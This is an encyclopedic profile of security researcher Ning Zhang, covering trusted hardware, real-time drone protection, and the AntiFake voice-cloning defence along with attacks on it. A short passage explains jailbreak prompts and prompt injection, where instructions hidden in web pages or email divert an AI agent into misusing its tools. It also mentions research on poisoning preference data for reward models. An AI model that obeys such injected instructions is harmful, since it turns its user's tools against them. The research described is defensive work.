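# Ning Zhang, computer security researcher at Washington University in St. Louis

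## Education, career, students and awards

Ning Zhang is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at Washington University in St. Louis, where he leads the Computer Security and Privacy Laboratory. He joined the university in 2018 after eleven years as an engineer at the defence contractor Raytheon. He mainly studies the security of cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as drones, pacemakers and pipelines.

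Much of his research relies on the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the system, so that code inside it is protected even from the operating system. Code that controls a moving machine, such as a drone's flight controller, also has to run on time. Security researchers call this availability, meaning that a system does its work when people need it, even under attack. Miller, in *Building availability assurance in safety-critical cyberphysical systems*, reports that Zhang explains availability with a comparison. Losing access to a document for five seconds causes no trouble, but losing access to a self-driving car or a surgical robot for that long can end badly.

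Zhang's work came to include artificial intelligence partly because cars, robots and voice assistants depend on it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, hard for people to notice, that causes a machine-learning model to produce a wrong output. Zhang's group has built attacks with such perturbations and has also used them in a tool called AntiFake to hinder voice cloning, which generates speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. Cloned speech can deceive listeners and pass speaker verification, software that checks whether a given person spoke the words in a recording.

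The group has more recently turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak prompt is text that a user writes to get a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. The danger is greater with AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, browsers or code, because a diverted agent can use those tools as well as produce text.

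### Education and Raytheon

Zhang earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied computer science, mathematics and economics for his bachelor's from 2000 to 2005, and computer science for his master's from 2005 to 2007. He worked at Raytheon from 2007 to 2018, leaving as a principal cyber engineer and technical lead.

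Public accounts of Zhang's years at Raytheon are brief. According to his McKelvey Engineering faculty page, *Ning Zhang*, he worked on protecting critical networked and cyber-physical infrastructure in a Raytheon unit called Cyber Security Innovations. In *The unseen war*, a profile for the engineering school's magazine, Greenbaum (2026) writes that early in his career Zhang worked with a defence contractor in Washington, D.C., on technology for settings "where failure is not theoretical". Greenbaum traces Zhang's conviction that engineers should build with the consequences of failure in mind to that period.

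Zhang worked while earning his doctorate at Virginia Tech, where he studied part-time under the computer scientist Wenjing Lou from 2011 to 2016. His dissertation was called "Attack and Defense with Hardware-Aided Security", and the papers he published as a student also cover both attack and defense. In 2016 he and his co-authors presented CaSE, which runs protected code inside a processor's cache, the small fast memory next to the computing cores. They also presented CacheKit that year, which uses inconsistencies between cache and main memory to hide from tools that inspect memory for intruders. He taught a graduate course in information security at Virginia Tech in the autumn of 2017, while still at Raytheon.

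### Washington University

Zhang joined WashU's Department of Computer Science and Engineering as an assistant professor in fall 2018 and became an associate professor in 2024. By spring 2026, according to Greenbaum, the university had recently named him the Spencer T. Olin Career Development Associate Professor, his latest title on record. The undated faculty page lists him only as associate professor.

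Since 2018 he has also been the primary coordinator of the university's master's programme in cybersecurity engineering, and he developed courses on the security of networks, software, and embedded and real-time systems. He advises the student hacking team, Bearshell, which competes in "capture the flag" contests, where teams break into or defend deliberately vulnerable systems. In 2022 he published, with Zack Kaplan and Stephen Cole, a capture-the-flag platform and exercises for an introductory security class.

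Zhang lists service on National Science Foundation review panels every year from 2020 to 2025 and on the editorial boards of two journals, one on networking and one on information forensics. He was general chair of the 2025 Symposium on Vehicle Security and Privacy.

### Doctoral graduates

Six people have completed doctorates under Zhang's supervision, five of them in spring 2025. The table follows the Computer Security & Privacy Laboratory's *Meet the Members* rather than Zhang's CV, which still lists those five as students.

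| Graduate | Dissertation | Finished | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruide Zhang | Hardware-Aided Privacy Protection and Cyber Defense for IoT | 2020 | Security researcher at ByteDance, then Google DeepMind |
| Jinwen Wang | Real-time System Availability in Cyber-physical Systems | 2025 | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Dallas |
| Zhiyuan Yu | Cyber-Physical Security Through the Lens of AI-Enabled Systems | 2025 | Assistant professor, Texas A&M University |
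| Ao Li | Understanding and Mitigating Timing Issues in Autonomous Systems | 2025 | None listed |
| Han Liu | Towards Secure and Privacy-preserving Machine Learning Systems | 2025 | Research scientist at Meta |
| Yuhao Wu | System Security Foundations for AI-Enabled Systems | 2025 | Security researcher at Palo Alto Networks |

Ruide Zhang, whom Lou co-supervised, worked on privacy in internet of things devices. His paper PrivacyScope presents an automatic analysis for finding private data leaks from programs in trusted execution environments.

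Jinwen Wang's dissertation is the closest to Zhang's main research interest. Wang was first author on RT-TEE, a design that uses trusted hardware to keep a real-time system responsive under attack. In *My Research*, he describes a later system, AvaGPU, that offers similar guarantees for security-critical jobs on a graphics processor, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

Ao Li studied how timing affects availability. Software in a self-driving car can compute the right answer and still fail if the answer arrives late. His work with Zhang includes PolyRhythm, a 2022 attack that tunes itself to slow other programs on a shared machine, and a study of how variations in running time degrade the software a robot uses to map its surroundings and locate itself.

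Han Liu studied how attacks can delay machine learning systems. SlowLiDAR, which he and Zhang published with three colleagues in 2023, uses adversarial inputs to slow down a laser-based object detector. Such inputs are usually designed to cause detection errors instead. Liu also studied whether the explanations that accompany some models' decisions help an outsider work out whose data was used to train them.

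Zhiyuan Yu worked on the widest range of topics of the six. He and Zhang developed HeatDeCam, which finds hidden cameras by the heat they give off, and XCheck, which detects tampering in 3D-printed medical devices by comparing a CT scan of the device with the original design. Yu was also first author on AntiFake and on the group's study of jailbreak prompts. Yuhao Wu first studied flaws in how devices update their firmware, the built-in software that runs their hardware, and later studied the security of AI agents.

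Zhang's CV, from the first half of 2025, names four further doctoral students: Oliver Yuanhaur Chang, Tomson Li, Ching-Hsiang Chan and Steven Thompson.

### Collaborators

The computer science bibliography dblp lists the WashU professor as *Ning Zhang 0017*, alongside thirty numbered namesakes, including people at Tsinghua University, Facebook and the University of Manchester. His entry may contain errors, since it includes a 2022 article on stock prediction for high-frequency trading that is not in his CV and has little in common with the rest of his work.

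His longest collaboration is with Lou, his former adviser, and Thomas Hou. The three published together from 2012 to 2023 on trusted hardware, cloud data privacy, radio spectrum sharing and blockchain consensus, the procedure by which computers with no central authority agree on a common record. Kun Sun joined them in 2015. Sun and Zhang have worked together mostly on TrustZone, the trusted execution environment in Arm processors, which are common in phones and embedded devices. Their joint papers study how information leaks from TrustZone, how it can be used to monitor the operating system, and how programmers can write safer applications for it in the Rust language.

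Zhang works with Sanjoy Baruah and Chris Gill on real-time scheduling, the theory of deciding when each task runs so that every task meets its deadline. Zhang needs this theory because security checks take time, and a check that makes a controller miss its deadline is itself harmful. Designers of real-time systems reserve enough time for each task's worst case, but most runs finish early. A 2024 paper with Baruah addresses the problem by using the leftover time to check the program's data. Zhang's papers with Gill cover elastic scheduling, in which tasks can run more or less often as the load changes, and interference between programs that share hardware.

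Yevgeniy Vorobeychik works with Zhang on adversarial machine learning. They began in 2019 with a paper on classifiers that attackers try to evade, and by 2025 they were studying the poisoning of preference data, the human choices between answers that developers use to train reward models, which score a language model's output. Chaowei Xiao also co-authored the 2019 paper. His later work with Zhang covers adversarial audio, language models that reproduce protected code, jailbreak prompts and prompt injection. Umar Iqbal, who co-supervised Yuhao Wu, works with Zhang on AI agents and apps built on language models. Their projects include IsolateGPT, an architecture that isolates the apps in an agent system from one another, and a measurement of how much data such apps collect.

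### Grants and awards

In 2023 the NSF gave Zhang a CAREER award, its grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. Miller reports that the award provides nearly $521,000 over five years for research on threats to the availability of cyber-physical systems. The project aims to assure availability on machines that mix different kinds of hardware, trace how information flows through software so that the system can recover selectively after an attack, and stop one program from slowing another. Wang's and Li's dissertations address much the same problems.

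He had worked on a related question under an earlier three-year, $1.2 million NSF grant led by Thidapat Chantem of Virginia Tech. According to McKelvey Engineering's *Zhang, team work to keep cyberphysical systems secure, predictable*, he was one of five co-investigators, and the team aimed to balance security against predictable timing. Greenbaum names the Office of Naval Research, the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, Mastercard and Intel among Zhang's other sponsors.

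Several of Zhang's papers have won awards, most of them in 2023. That year a study of privacy leaks in mobile notification systems won the best paper award at the conference on Dependable Systems and Networks. XCheck won a distinguished artifact award, given for the code and data that accompany a paper, at the USENIX Security Symposium. The Real-Time Systems Symposium gave Zhang, Baruah and four colleagues an outstanding paper award for a close examination of the "butterfly attack", a proposed way to destabilise a physical controller by manipulating the timing of its software. In 2024 the jailbreak study won a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, and Zhang's team was one of the winners of the Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge.

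On 10 November 2025, WashU gave Zhang a Provost's Research Excellence Award, which recognises exemplary researchers across the university. Suhl (2025), in *McKelvey Engineering faculty, students receive Provost's Research Excellence Award*, names only one other faculty recipient from the engineering school that year, the biomedical engineer Rohit Pappu.

The record of his Army honours is less clear. Zhang's CV lists an Early Career Program award from the Army Research Office in 2024 and a separate honour, an Army Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), in 2025. Under the rules in the Army Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022), a university can apply for the Early Career Program award on behalf of someone with fewer than five years on the tenure track, and the grant pays at most $120,000 a year for three years. The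 PECASE is not open to applications. Army programme managers nominate candidates from proposals they have already received, and the Army makes the awards with the White House. A PECASE can pay up to $200,000 a year for five years.

Greenbaum writes that Zhang received a 2025 "early career award for scientists and engineers" from the Army Research Office. That wording matches the title of the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE) without the word "Presidential". However, Zhang is not among the nearly 400 PECASE recipients the White House (2025) announced on 14 January 2025, six of whom were listed under the Army Research Office. In *Ning Zhang*, the biography on his laboratory's website, Zhang mentions the Early Career Program award but no presidential one. The award Greenbaum describes supports a project called Cyberphysical Reasoning Foundation, in which Zhang's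 students test how subtle physical changes to a scene alter what an AI system perceives, and whether those effects hold up outside the laboratory.

An Army Early Career Program award can lead to a presidential award, the PECASE. When the computer scientist Rose Yu won the Army award, UC San Diego's *Rose Yu Receives Army Early Career Program Award* noted that the same proposal was under consideration for a PECASE, and she is on the January 2025 PECASE list under the Department of Defense. Zhang may have followed the same route a little later, with an Army decision in 2025 that came too late for that list. This would reconcile Zhang's CV with the magazine, but it is a guess, and the CV is the only source so far for the presidential award.

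## Trusted hardware and the security of physical machines

### CaSE and secrets in memory

In his early research on trusted hardware, Zhang studied how to keep secrets, such as encryption keys, from someone who has stolen a phone or taken over its operating system. CaSE, his 2016 design for running code inside a processor's cache, was a response to a gap in Arm's TrustZone.

TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs sensitive code in memory the normal world cannot read. However, TrustZone does not encrypt that memory. Main memory sits in chips outside the processor, which keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off. In a cold boot attack, a thief restarts the device with a malicious operating system, or moves the memory chips to another machine, and reads what is left in them,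 including the secure world's data.

Earlier defences moved keys out of main memory and into the processor, but they relied on an uncompromised operating system to set this up. *CaSE* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who can both take over the operating system and read the memory chips. Taking over the operating system also gives the attacker access to the normal world's cache and registers inside the processor, but not the secure world's. The paper assumes that a thief holding the device cannot use special hardware to read any of the cache or registers. It excludes side channels, which leak information about a running program through its timing or power use.

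A program protected by CaSE stays encrypted in main memory. When a user calls it, a small controller copies it, still encrypted, into the processor's second-level cache and locks that part of the cache so that other programs cannot push the contents out to main memory. The controller then checks and decrypts the program in the cache, where the processor runs it. A thief who reads the memory chips finds only the encrypted version. TrustZone keeps out the operating system, which runs in the "normal world", because each line of cache carries a bit marking it as secure or normal, and the normal world cannot read secure lines.

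CaSE was hard to build because caches are normally hidden from programmers. Arm's public documents did not explain which memory addresses go to which cache lines, so the researchers worked it out by experiment. Decryption caused another problem because the processor has separate first-level caches for instructions and data. Freshly decrypted code lands in the data cache, so the processor would fetch the old encrypted code and fail. The usual remedy, flushing the cache to main memory, would have exposed the code. CaSE instead writes the decrypted code directly to the second-level cache, which holds both instructions and data.

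CaSE caused little slowdown when the team tested it on a development board with a single-core Cortex-A8 processor. Encrypting one kilobyte in the secure world took about 448 microseconds, including less than 3 microseconds to switch between worlds, and encryption ran almost as fast as an unprotected version. Locking one of the cache's eight sections slowed the whole system by at most 3%, though performance dropped faster once more than 60% of the cache was locked. Each section holds only 32 kilobytes, so CaSE suits small programs such as encryption libraries.

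CaSE can also run a program in the normal world's cache, which keeps application code that may contain bugs out of the secure world. The operating system has to stop while the program runs, and the controller has to set up and clear the cache each time. In this mode, checking the operating system's core for tampering took 27 milliseconds, including about 6 for decryption.

Two years later, *TruSense* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that TrustZone itself can leak encryption keys. The secure and normal worlds cannot read each other's cache lines, but they compete for the same cache space. An attacker in the normal world fills the cache with data, triggers an encryption in the secure world, and then times how long the data takes to reload. Slow loads show which lines the encryption pushed out, and the pattern over many encryptions reveals the key. On a Cortex-A8, a compromised operating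 system recovered a full 128-bit key in 2.5 seconds, and an ordinary app with no special permissions did so within 14 minutes. The attack worked against a version of the AES cipher that uses lookup tables. Flushing the cache at every switch between worlds should stop the leak, but *TruSense* warns that the slowdown could be prohibitive.

### Availability and RT-TEE

CaSE was not designed to prevent denial of service, on the grounds that a thief holding a phone can turn it off anyway. That makes sense for a phone, but an attacker who breaks into a drone's software may be far away while the drone is in the air. Even CaSE's 27-millisecond check, harmless on a phone, could stall a flight controller for longer than is safe.

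A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability by itself. The normal operating system usually controls when the secure world runs, as well as many of the sensors and motors. Attackers who take over the operating system can therefore keep the protected code from running, even if they cannot read or alter it.

Suppose a drone's control task needs 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 10. The task reads the motion sensors, works out a correction and sets the motor speeds. An attacker who controls the operating system could give the task no time at all. The attacker could also halve the processor's speed, so that the same work takes about 4 milliseconds and is only half finished when its 2 milliseconds run out. Or the attacker could keep the sensor connection busy for 9 of the 10 milliseconds, so that the task gets its processor time but receives its readings too late to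 use them. None of these attacks requires reading or changing the task's code.

RT-TEE, which Zhang's group presented in 2022, is meant to stop such attacks even when an attacker controls the operating system. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) list its hardware requirements in *Demo*, a short paper for a live demonstration. The secure world must be able to inspect every request to a device. RT-TEE also needs a timer that can take the processor back from untrusted software, and a clock that the attacker cannot alter.

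RT-TEE schedules processor time in two layers. A top-level scheduler divides time between the secure world and the normal world, and a second scheduler inside each world chooses which of its tasks to run. Only the top-level scheduler and the secure world's own scheduler must be trustworthy. The normal world's scheduler is much more complicated, but it can't take time from the secure world even if it is faulty or hostile. In the drone example, when the secure timer goes off, the processor interrupts the operating system and runs the control task.

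Deciding how much time to reserve is hard because the amount needed depends on when the scheduler provides it. Suppose the top-level scheduler guarantees the secure world 2 milliseconds in every 10, but not at a fixed time. It could provide them at the start of one 10-millisecond window and at the end of the next, leaving a gap of 16 milliseconds. A control task that became ready just after the first slot would miss its deadline. Guaranteeing 2 milliseconds in every 5 would be safe, because the longest gap would be 6 milliseconds, but it would reserve twice as much of the processor. Aligning the slots with the task would avoid this waste. RT-TEE uses compositional schedulability analysis, a branch of scheduling theory, to guarantee that each world has enough time reserved for its tasks.

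A controller needs access to its sensors and motors as well as processor time, so RT-TEE also puts two checks on input and output. The first blocks harmful requests based on their destination and content. The second limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a device. Without that limit, an urgent task could be stuck waiting for an unimportant one, a problem called priority inversion.

The secure world also needs drivers, the programs that operate each device. Drivers are often large, and every line of code added to the secure world could introduce a bug. RT-TEE avoids most of that code by recording the messages that a driver sends to a device and replaying them when the secure world needs the device. This works because a real-time controller is predictable and tends to repeat the same few requests. In *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues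 (2024) describe running full-featured drivers in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the secure world, for requests from the normal world that need them.

The demonstration simulated a single attack. Wang and colleagues tried to halve the processor's speed, as in the drone example, while software estimated a drone's position from a dataset recorded in a machine hall at ETH Zurich. On the baseline, an existing TrustZone system called OP-TEE, the attack made the drone stray more than 3 metres from its true path at one stage, enough to crash it into machinery. RT-TEE refused the request to slow the processor while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. For the main paper, *RT-TEE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built prototypes on two families of Arm processor, one for more powerful devices and one for small embedded controllers. They tested the system on a simulated rover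 and plane, and on a quadcopter in both simulation and real flight.

Other researchers have since tried to reduce the overhead of such protection or make it more practical. In *FC-TEE*, Lu, Xi and colleagues (2025) describe a lighter design for low-cost drones, which they compared with RT-TEE and tested on a real quadcopter. They report that it adds 2.7% to execution time on average. *Ringmaster* (2026) addresses a different drawback of isolation. A protected flight controller may still need the ordinary operating system to save data to a disk or communicate with a remote operator. Ringmaster lets protected programs use these services and keep running if the operating system stops providing them. In tests with a drone, it reduced data throughput by 0 to 3%.

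*Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) describes how protecting the secure world's time can also harm the normal world. Many small real-time operating systems keep time by counting regular signals from a timer. If trusted code runs for a while without allowing interruptions, the operating system can miss some signals and lose track of time, so its own tasks run at the wrong moments. Designers therefore have to consider the deadlines in both worlds, since a drone, for example, may depend on tasks in each.

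### Checking a mission and recovering from an attack

RT-TEE protects a machine while it runs, but an owner may also want proof afterwards that the machine did its job properly. ARI provides this through remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party evidence about the software it ran. The evidence covers both how the program ran and whether it ran on time, because an attacker may divert a delivery drone in mid-flight or make its program run late even if the right program was installed. Recording every step would slow the controller too much, so developers set a policy for how closely to measure different parts of the software, and the owner learns less about the parts measured lightly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested *ARI* on five cyber-physical platforms and asked 21 developers with varying skills to try it. In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) address the same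 problem on the autopilots of robotic vehicles and report shorter execution times than the leading earlier methods they tested.

Neither RT-TEE nor ARI repairs a program that an attacker has already corrupted. Many defences stop a program when they detect an attack, but Wang notes that an abrupt stop can itself be catastrophic in a physical machine. Gecko, which Wang, Ao Li and Zhang published in 2025, is designed to restore the software after an attack on its memory, with as little delay as possible. It fits the approach in *CAREER*, a WUSTL Computer Security & Privacy Laboratory project page that proposes dividing software into compartments and giving up some functions to keep the critical ones working.

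Zhang told McKelvey Engineering, in discussing an earlier project, that a falling drone that can still control its propellers should gain height before it begins recovery, so that it has room to recover and land safely.

### Using the physical world as evidence

Besides using trusted hardware to protect software, Zhang's group has looked for evidence in physical objects, which may be harder to forge than data. "Fabricating physical properties is very difficult," he says in WashU's *Keeping hackers at bay*, contrasting it with copying digital bits. He was talking about proving that an image is real, but the same reasoning applies to a manufactured part.

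*XCheck* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) checks medical devices that a hospital or manufacturer 3D-prints for a particular patient. An attacker who tampers with the printing could leave a hollow space inside an implant that looks perfect from the outside. XCheck compares a CT scan of the finished device with the original design, in both shape and material, and shows the differences to a technician or doctor, who can adjust how large a difference to tolerate. The user therefore does not have to trust the printer or its software. The team tested XCheck on 47 devices for different medical uses.

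Zhang says in McKelvey School of Engineering's *New approach to defend 3D printed medical devices from cyberattack* that XCheck "can't make the final decision" about whether a device is safe for a patient. A difference between scan and design may be a harmless printing flaw, so a person has to judge whether it matters medically. The comparison also depends on having a genuine copy of the design. If an attacker changed the design file before printing and the hospital used that same file for the check, the device would match.

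SIDE, a 2025 project Zhang worked on with Netanel Raviv and others, embeds identifying information in printed objects themselves so that investigators can trace where they came from. Its designers assume that someone may break an object to destroy the mark, or interfere with the software that adds it.

With PhySense, Zhang's group moved from checking objects to checking what a machine perceives. Zhang lists it among his 2024 publications as a defence against "physically realizable attacks" on autonomous systems, which someone can carry out in the real world without breaking into the car's computer, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. PhySense looks for inconsistencies in what the system perceives. If stickers cause a car's vision software to read a stop sign as a speed limit, for example, the sign's eight sides and its position at a junction do not fit the new label. This kind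 of check has fewer inconsistencies to detect if an attacker replaces the whole sign with a convincing fake, because the shape then matches the label. It also has to be quick, since the car may need to brake.

Zhang's Army-funded project, the Cyberphysical Reasoning Foundation, continues this work outside the laboratory, where a pattern that fools a vision system may fail in different light or from another angle. According to Greenbaum, the students are not focusing on any single attack and hope to use the results to design defences for AI systems where mistakes are dangerous.

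## Protecting voices from cloning, and Zhang's public statements on AI

AntiFake protects people's voices using adversarial perturbations, which PhySense defends machines against. It adds a perturbation to a recording before the speaker publishes it, so that anyone who tries to clone the speaker's voice from that recording gets a different voice.

### How AntiFake works

Modern cloning software needs only a few seconds of speech. A component called an encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The software then uses the embedding to generate speech from whatever text the attacker types. Developers train encoders to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever the person is saying, and distant embeddings for different people.

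AntiFake works by changing the embedding. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, start with an original recording x and search for a small signal δ to add to it. The speaker publishes x' = x + δ instead of x. People should hear the same voice in both, but an encoder should extract a different voice from x'. The search tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ)

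Here g(x) is the embedding of x, and D is the distance between two embeddings. M measures how noticeable δ is to a listener, and α is the weight given to M. A larger α gives cleaner sound but weaker protection.

The program finds δ in small steps. At each step, it runs the altered recording through the encoder, calculates how changes to the signal would affect the embedding, and adjusts δ accordingly. In the team's tests, the 1,000 steps for each recording took just over three minutes on a powerful graphics card.

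Moving the embedding as far as possible could alert the attacker, because cloning software given an extreme embedding may produce silence or whistling. AntiFake therefore has two ways of limiting the move. One sets a threshold distance and gives little reward for going beyond it. The other pulls the embedding towards that of another real person, which tends to make the clone sound more natural. To choose that person, the program picks five speakers at random from a public collection, and the user rates how different each one sounds from the user's own voice. The program combines these ratings with the distances between the embeddings.

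Many encoders cut a recording into short segments and combine their embeddings, so a few segments that still resemble the speaker can keep the combined embedding close to the original. AntiFake gives more weight to the segments whose embeddings have changed least.

A speaker can't know which cloning software an attacker will use, and a perturbation designed for one encoder may not work against another. Yu and his co-authors therefore compute δ against four encoders that have different designs and training data. They reason that every good encoder must pick up the features that distinguish one voice from another, so a change that misleads all four will probably mislead another encoder too.

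They checked this on ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose encoder they could not inspect. Perturbations computed against a single encoder stopped at most 17% of ElevenLabs clones from passing speaker verification. Those computed against the pairs of encoders they tried stopped 85% to 89%, and those computed against all four stopped 97.7%. But the protected recordings' sound quality, which an automatic model scored on a five-point scale, fell from about 3.8 with one encoder to 3.4 with four.

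To keep the perturbation δ hard to hear, AntiFake puts more of it at frequencies that people hear poorly, based on measurements of human hearing. It also accounts for the speech's loudness, because loud speech can mask noise that would stand out against a quiet voice. Earlier methods mostly limited the perturbation's overall size, which could leave it audible.

### AntiFake's own tests

The team tested AntiFake on recordings of 100 speakers from four public collections. They cloned the voices with ElevenLabs and four open-source speech synthesizers, using 24 sentences that an attacker might want, some taken from social media posts and bank passphrases. From the 60,000 resulting clips, they selected 600 that sounded like the victim and had fooled a speaker verification system, 200 for each of three such systems. They then protected the original recordings and repeated the cloning.

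Between 98.5% and 100% of the new clones failed verification, depending on the system and on how AntiFake limited the change. Human raters scored the clones' difference from the victim's voice at almost 4.9 out of 5. The paper's main result is a protection rate above 95%, even against a synthesizer whose inner workings the team didn't know.

That last part of the claim rests only on the ElevenLabs results. The paper acknowledges that the encoders in the four open-source synthesizers overlap with the four that AntiFake uses to compute δ. It argues that the results for smaller sets of encoders show protection carrying over to unfamiliar systems, but those results vary widely. Perturbations computed against three encoders stopped only 25% of clones from TorToiSe when its encoder was the one left out.

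Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the protection with four standard kinds of audio processing, such as lowering the sampling rate and filtering out some frequencies. Filtering weakened the protection most, but it also blurred the speech, and none of the resulting clones passed verification. They then tried a slower attack that repeatedly altered the recording, guided by the verification system's confidence score. Three of 100 attempts passed, each after roughly 8,000 to 9,000 rounds, and none passed when the score was hidden.

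The 24 human participants, whom the team chose to cover a range of ages and education levels, tested how easy AntiFake was to use. They gave it an average score of 87.6 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the usual average is 68. They transcribed the protected recordings correctly and rated the sound quality at 3.54 out of 5. Four wanted a simpler, one-click version.

The public version of AntiFake has remained a tool for programmers. The code in WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake* runs from a command line, and users have to install its components first. In November 2023, Michigan Public's *Worried about AI hijacking your voice for a deepfake?* had described AntiFake as something people could use as an app or on the web. The code uses three of the four encoders by default to save computing power, so someone who keeps the standard settings may get weaker protection than the paper reports.

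### The Voice Cloning Challenge

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced its Voice Cloning Challenge in autumn 2023. The challenge was taking entries in January, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FTC offering cash prizes for ideas to crack down on voice cloning* (2024). Scammers were cloning voices to impersonate relatives and company executives, and the agency wanted ideas for preventing such fraud, detecting it during a call, or checking recordings afterwards.

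On 8 April 2024 the FTC named Zhang's project, DeFake, one of three top entries, which shared $35,000. The other two were AI Detect and OriginStory. AI Detect, from the company OmniSpeech, looks for differences between real and synthetic speech. OriginStory uses sensors in a recording device to pick up signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, as proof that a human is talking. A fourth entry, from Pindrop Security, won recognition but no money because the company was too large to qualify.

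The FTC called DeFake "a form of watermarking", which could be misleading. A watermark usually helps people trace a recording or recognise it as synthetic, whereas DeFake's distortions are meant to spoil any voice clone made from the recording.

AntiFake came before DeFake. Zhang presented AntiFake at a conference in Copenhagen on 27 November 2023, more than a month before the FTC took entries. Ballard writes in *DeFake tool protects voice recordings from cybercriminals* that DeFake builds on Zhang's earlier work against unauthorised speech synthesis. Greenbaum reverses the order in his 2026 profile, writing that winning the challenge led to AntiFake. It is unclear how much the two tools differ technically. Zhang explained DeFake in almost the same words he had used for AntiFake a few months earlier.

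The prize is weak evidence of how well DeFake works. The judges did not test the entries under real-world conditions, according to Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest*. They considered whether each idea was practical, how much work it left to consumers, and whether it could keep up with changing technology. The FTC writes in *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) that it and the judges also considered possible workarounds, and that there was "still no silver bullet".

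Zhang has suggested building the protection into phones. In St. Louis Public Radio's *Researchers race to keep up with improving AI voice clones* (2024), he points out that a person who answers an unknown number with "Hello, who's there?" has already given a scammer enough speech to copy their voice. The phone could add the perturbation during such calls, but it would have to do so almost instantly. The 2023 version of AntiFake needed minutes to process a clip of a few seconds.

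### Cleaning protected recordings

Yu and his co-authors warned in 2023 that better methods of cleaning audio might remove AntiFake's perturbations without any knowledge of the original voice. Fan, Chen and colleagues presented such a method in *De-AntiFake*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the attack they consider, the attacker collects protected recordings from the internet, cleans them and clones the voice without knowing which protection the speaker used.

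The researchers used six models to clone voices from recordings of 25 speakers, then measured what share of the clones two speaker verification systems, d-vector and x-vector, accepted as the real speaker. For recordings protected with AntiFake, cleaning raised the share accepted from 16.4% to 76.2% on the d-vector system and from 15.2% to 66.0% on the x-vector system. The table shows the results for each cloning model.

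| Cloning model | Encoder among AntiFake's four? | d-vector, before and after cleaning | x-vector, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | Yes | 2.9% → 68.9% | 3.4% → 67.2% |
| SV2TTS | Yes | 0.0% → 74.4% | 1.9% → 65.4% |
| TorToiSe | Yes | 4.2% → 72.5% | 5.9% → 62.7% |
| DiffVC | Yes | 4.0% → 82.3% | 2.9% → 67.3% |
| OpenVoice | No | 40.5% → 77.6% | 43.3% → 62.5% |
| SeedVC | No | 45.5% → 80.5% | 33.1% → 70.2% |

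Subtracting these figures from 100 doesn't make them directly comparable with AntiFake's protection rate. Yu's team took clones that had fooled a particular verification system and counted how many no longer did once the recordings were protected. Fan's team counted acceptances among clones that had fooled at least one of its two systems when made from unprotected recordings. The teams also used different verification systems, and only three cloning models, YourTTS, SV2TTS and TorToiSe, appear in both studies.

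Even before cleaning, AntiFake was also less effective against models whose encoders it does not cover. At most 6% of clones from the four covered models were accepted, compared with 33% to 46% from OpenVoice and SeedVC, which are not covered. The strong result on ElevenLabs may therefore not hold for other unfamiliar systems, and new cloning models appear all the time.

The study supports AntiFake's own tests on one point, that simple audio processing of the kind Yu's team had tried did little to raise the average share of clones either system accepted. On the x-vector system, however, acceptance of YourTTS clones rose from 3% to 33%.

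Fan and colleagues found the same problem in two other tools that protect voices with perturbations, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. Verification systems accepted, on average, 72% to 86% of the clones made from cleaned recordings. Even when the researchers recomputed AttackVC's perturbations with full knowledge of the cleaning method, more than 80% of clones passed the d-vector system. Twenty listeners also judged that clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones. The researchers conclude that such tools may give people a false sense of security.

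*TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a speech model, also reports that the De-AntiFake method weakens AntiFake, cutting its protection rate from 97% to 41%. That is a smaller drop than one might expect from the 2025 figures, but it still leaves most voices unprotected.

A newer defence, *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026), sets a strict limit on how audible the perturbation can be at each moment and frequency, instead of balancing sound quality against protection throughout the search. It took 1 to 4 seconds per recording, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake at its standard 1,000 steps. On ElevenLabs, AntiFake protected more recordings (81.8% against 71.5%), but its predicted sound quality was lower, at 2.3 out of 5 against 3.4. The new method's protection mostly survived the four simple kinds of audio processing that Xu tested, but these are much weaker than the cleaning that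 defeated AntiFake.

*SceneGuard* (2025) protects recordings with audible background noise that suits their setting, on the view that imperceptible perturbations are too fragile. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice cloning models, includes one that runs protected recordings through noise-removal software before cloning them. A defence that works only on untouched recordings would do badly on this test.

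### The value of an imperfect defence

Zhang has said that AntiFake was inspired by Glaze, a tool built by University of Chicago researchers to protect artists' images from AI imitation. In Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the university, says that no security system gives complete protection, but that AntiFake can "raise the bar" and limit voice-cloning attacks to a smaller group with the motivation and resources. Fewer people would then fall victim to voice scams, and there would be less bullying with fake audio in schools.

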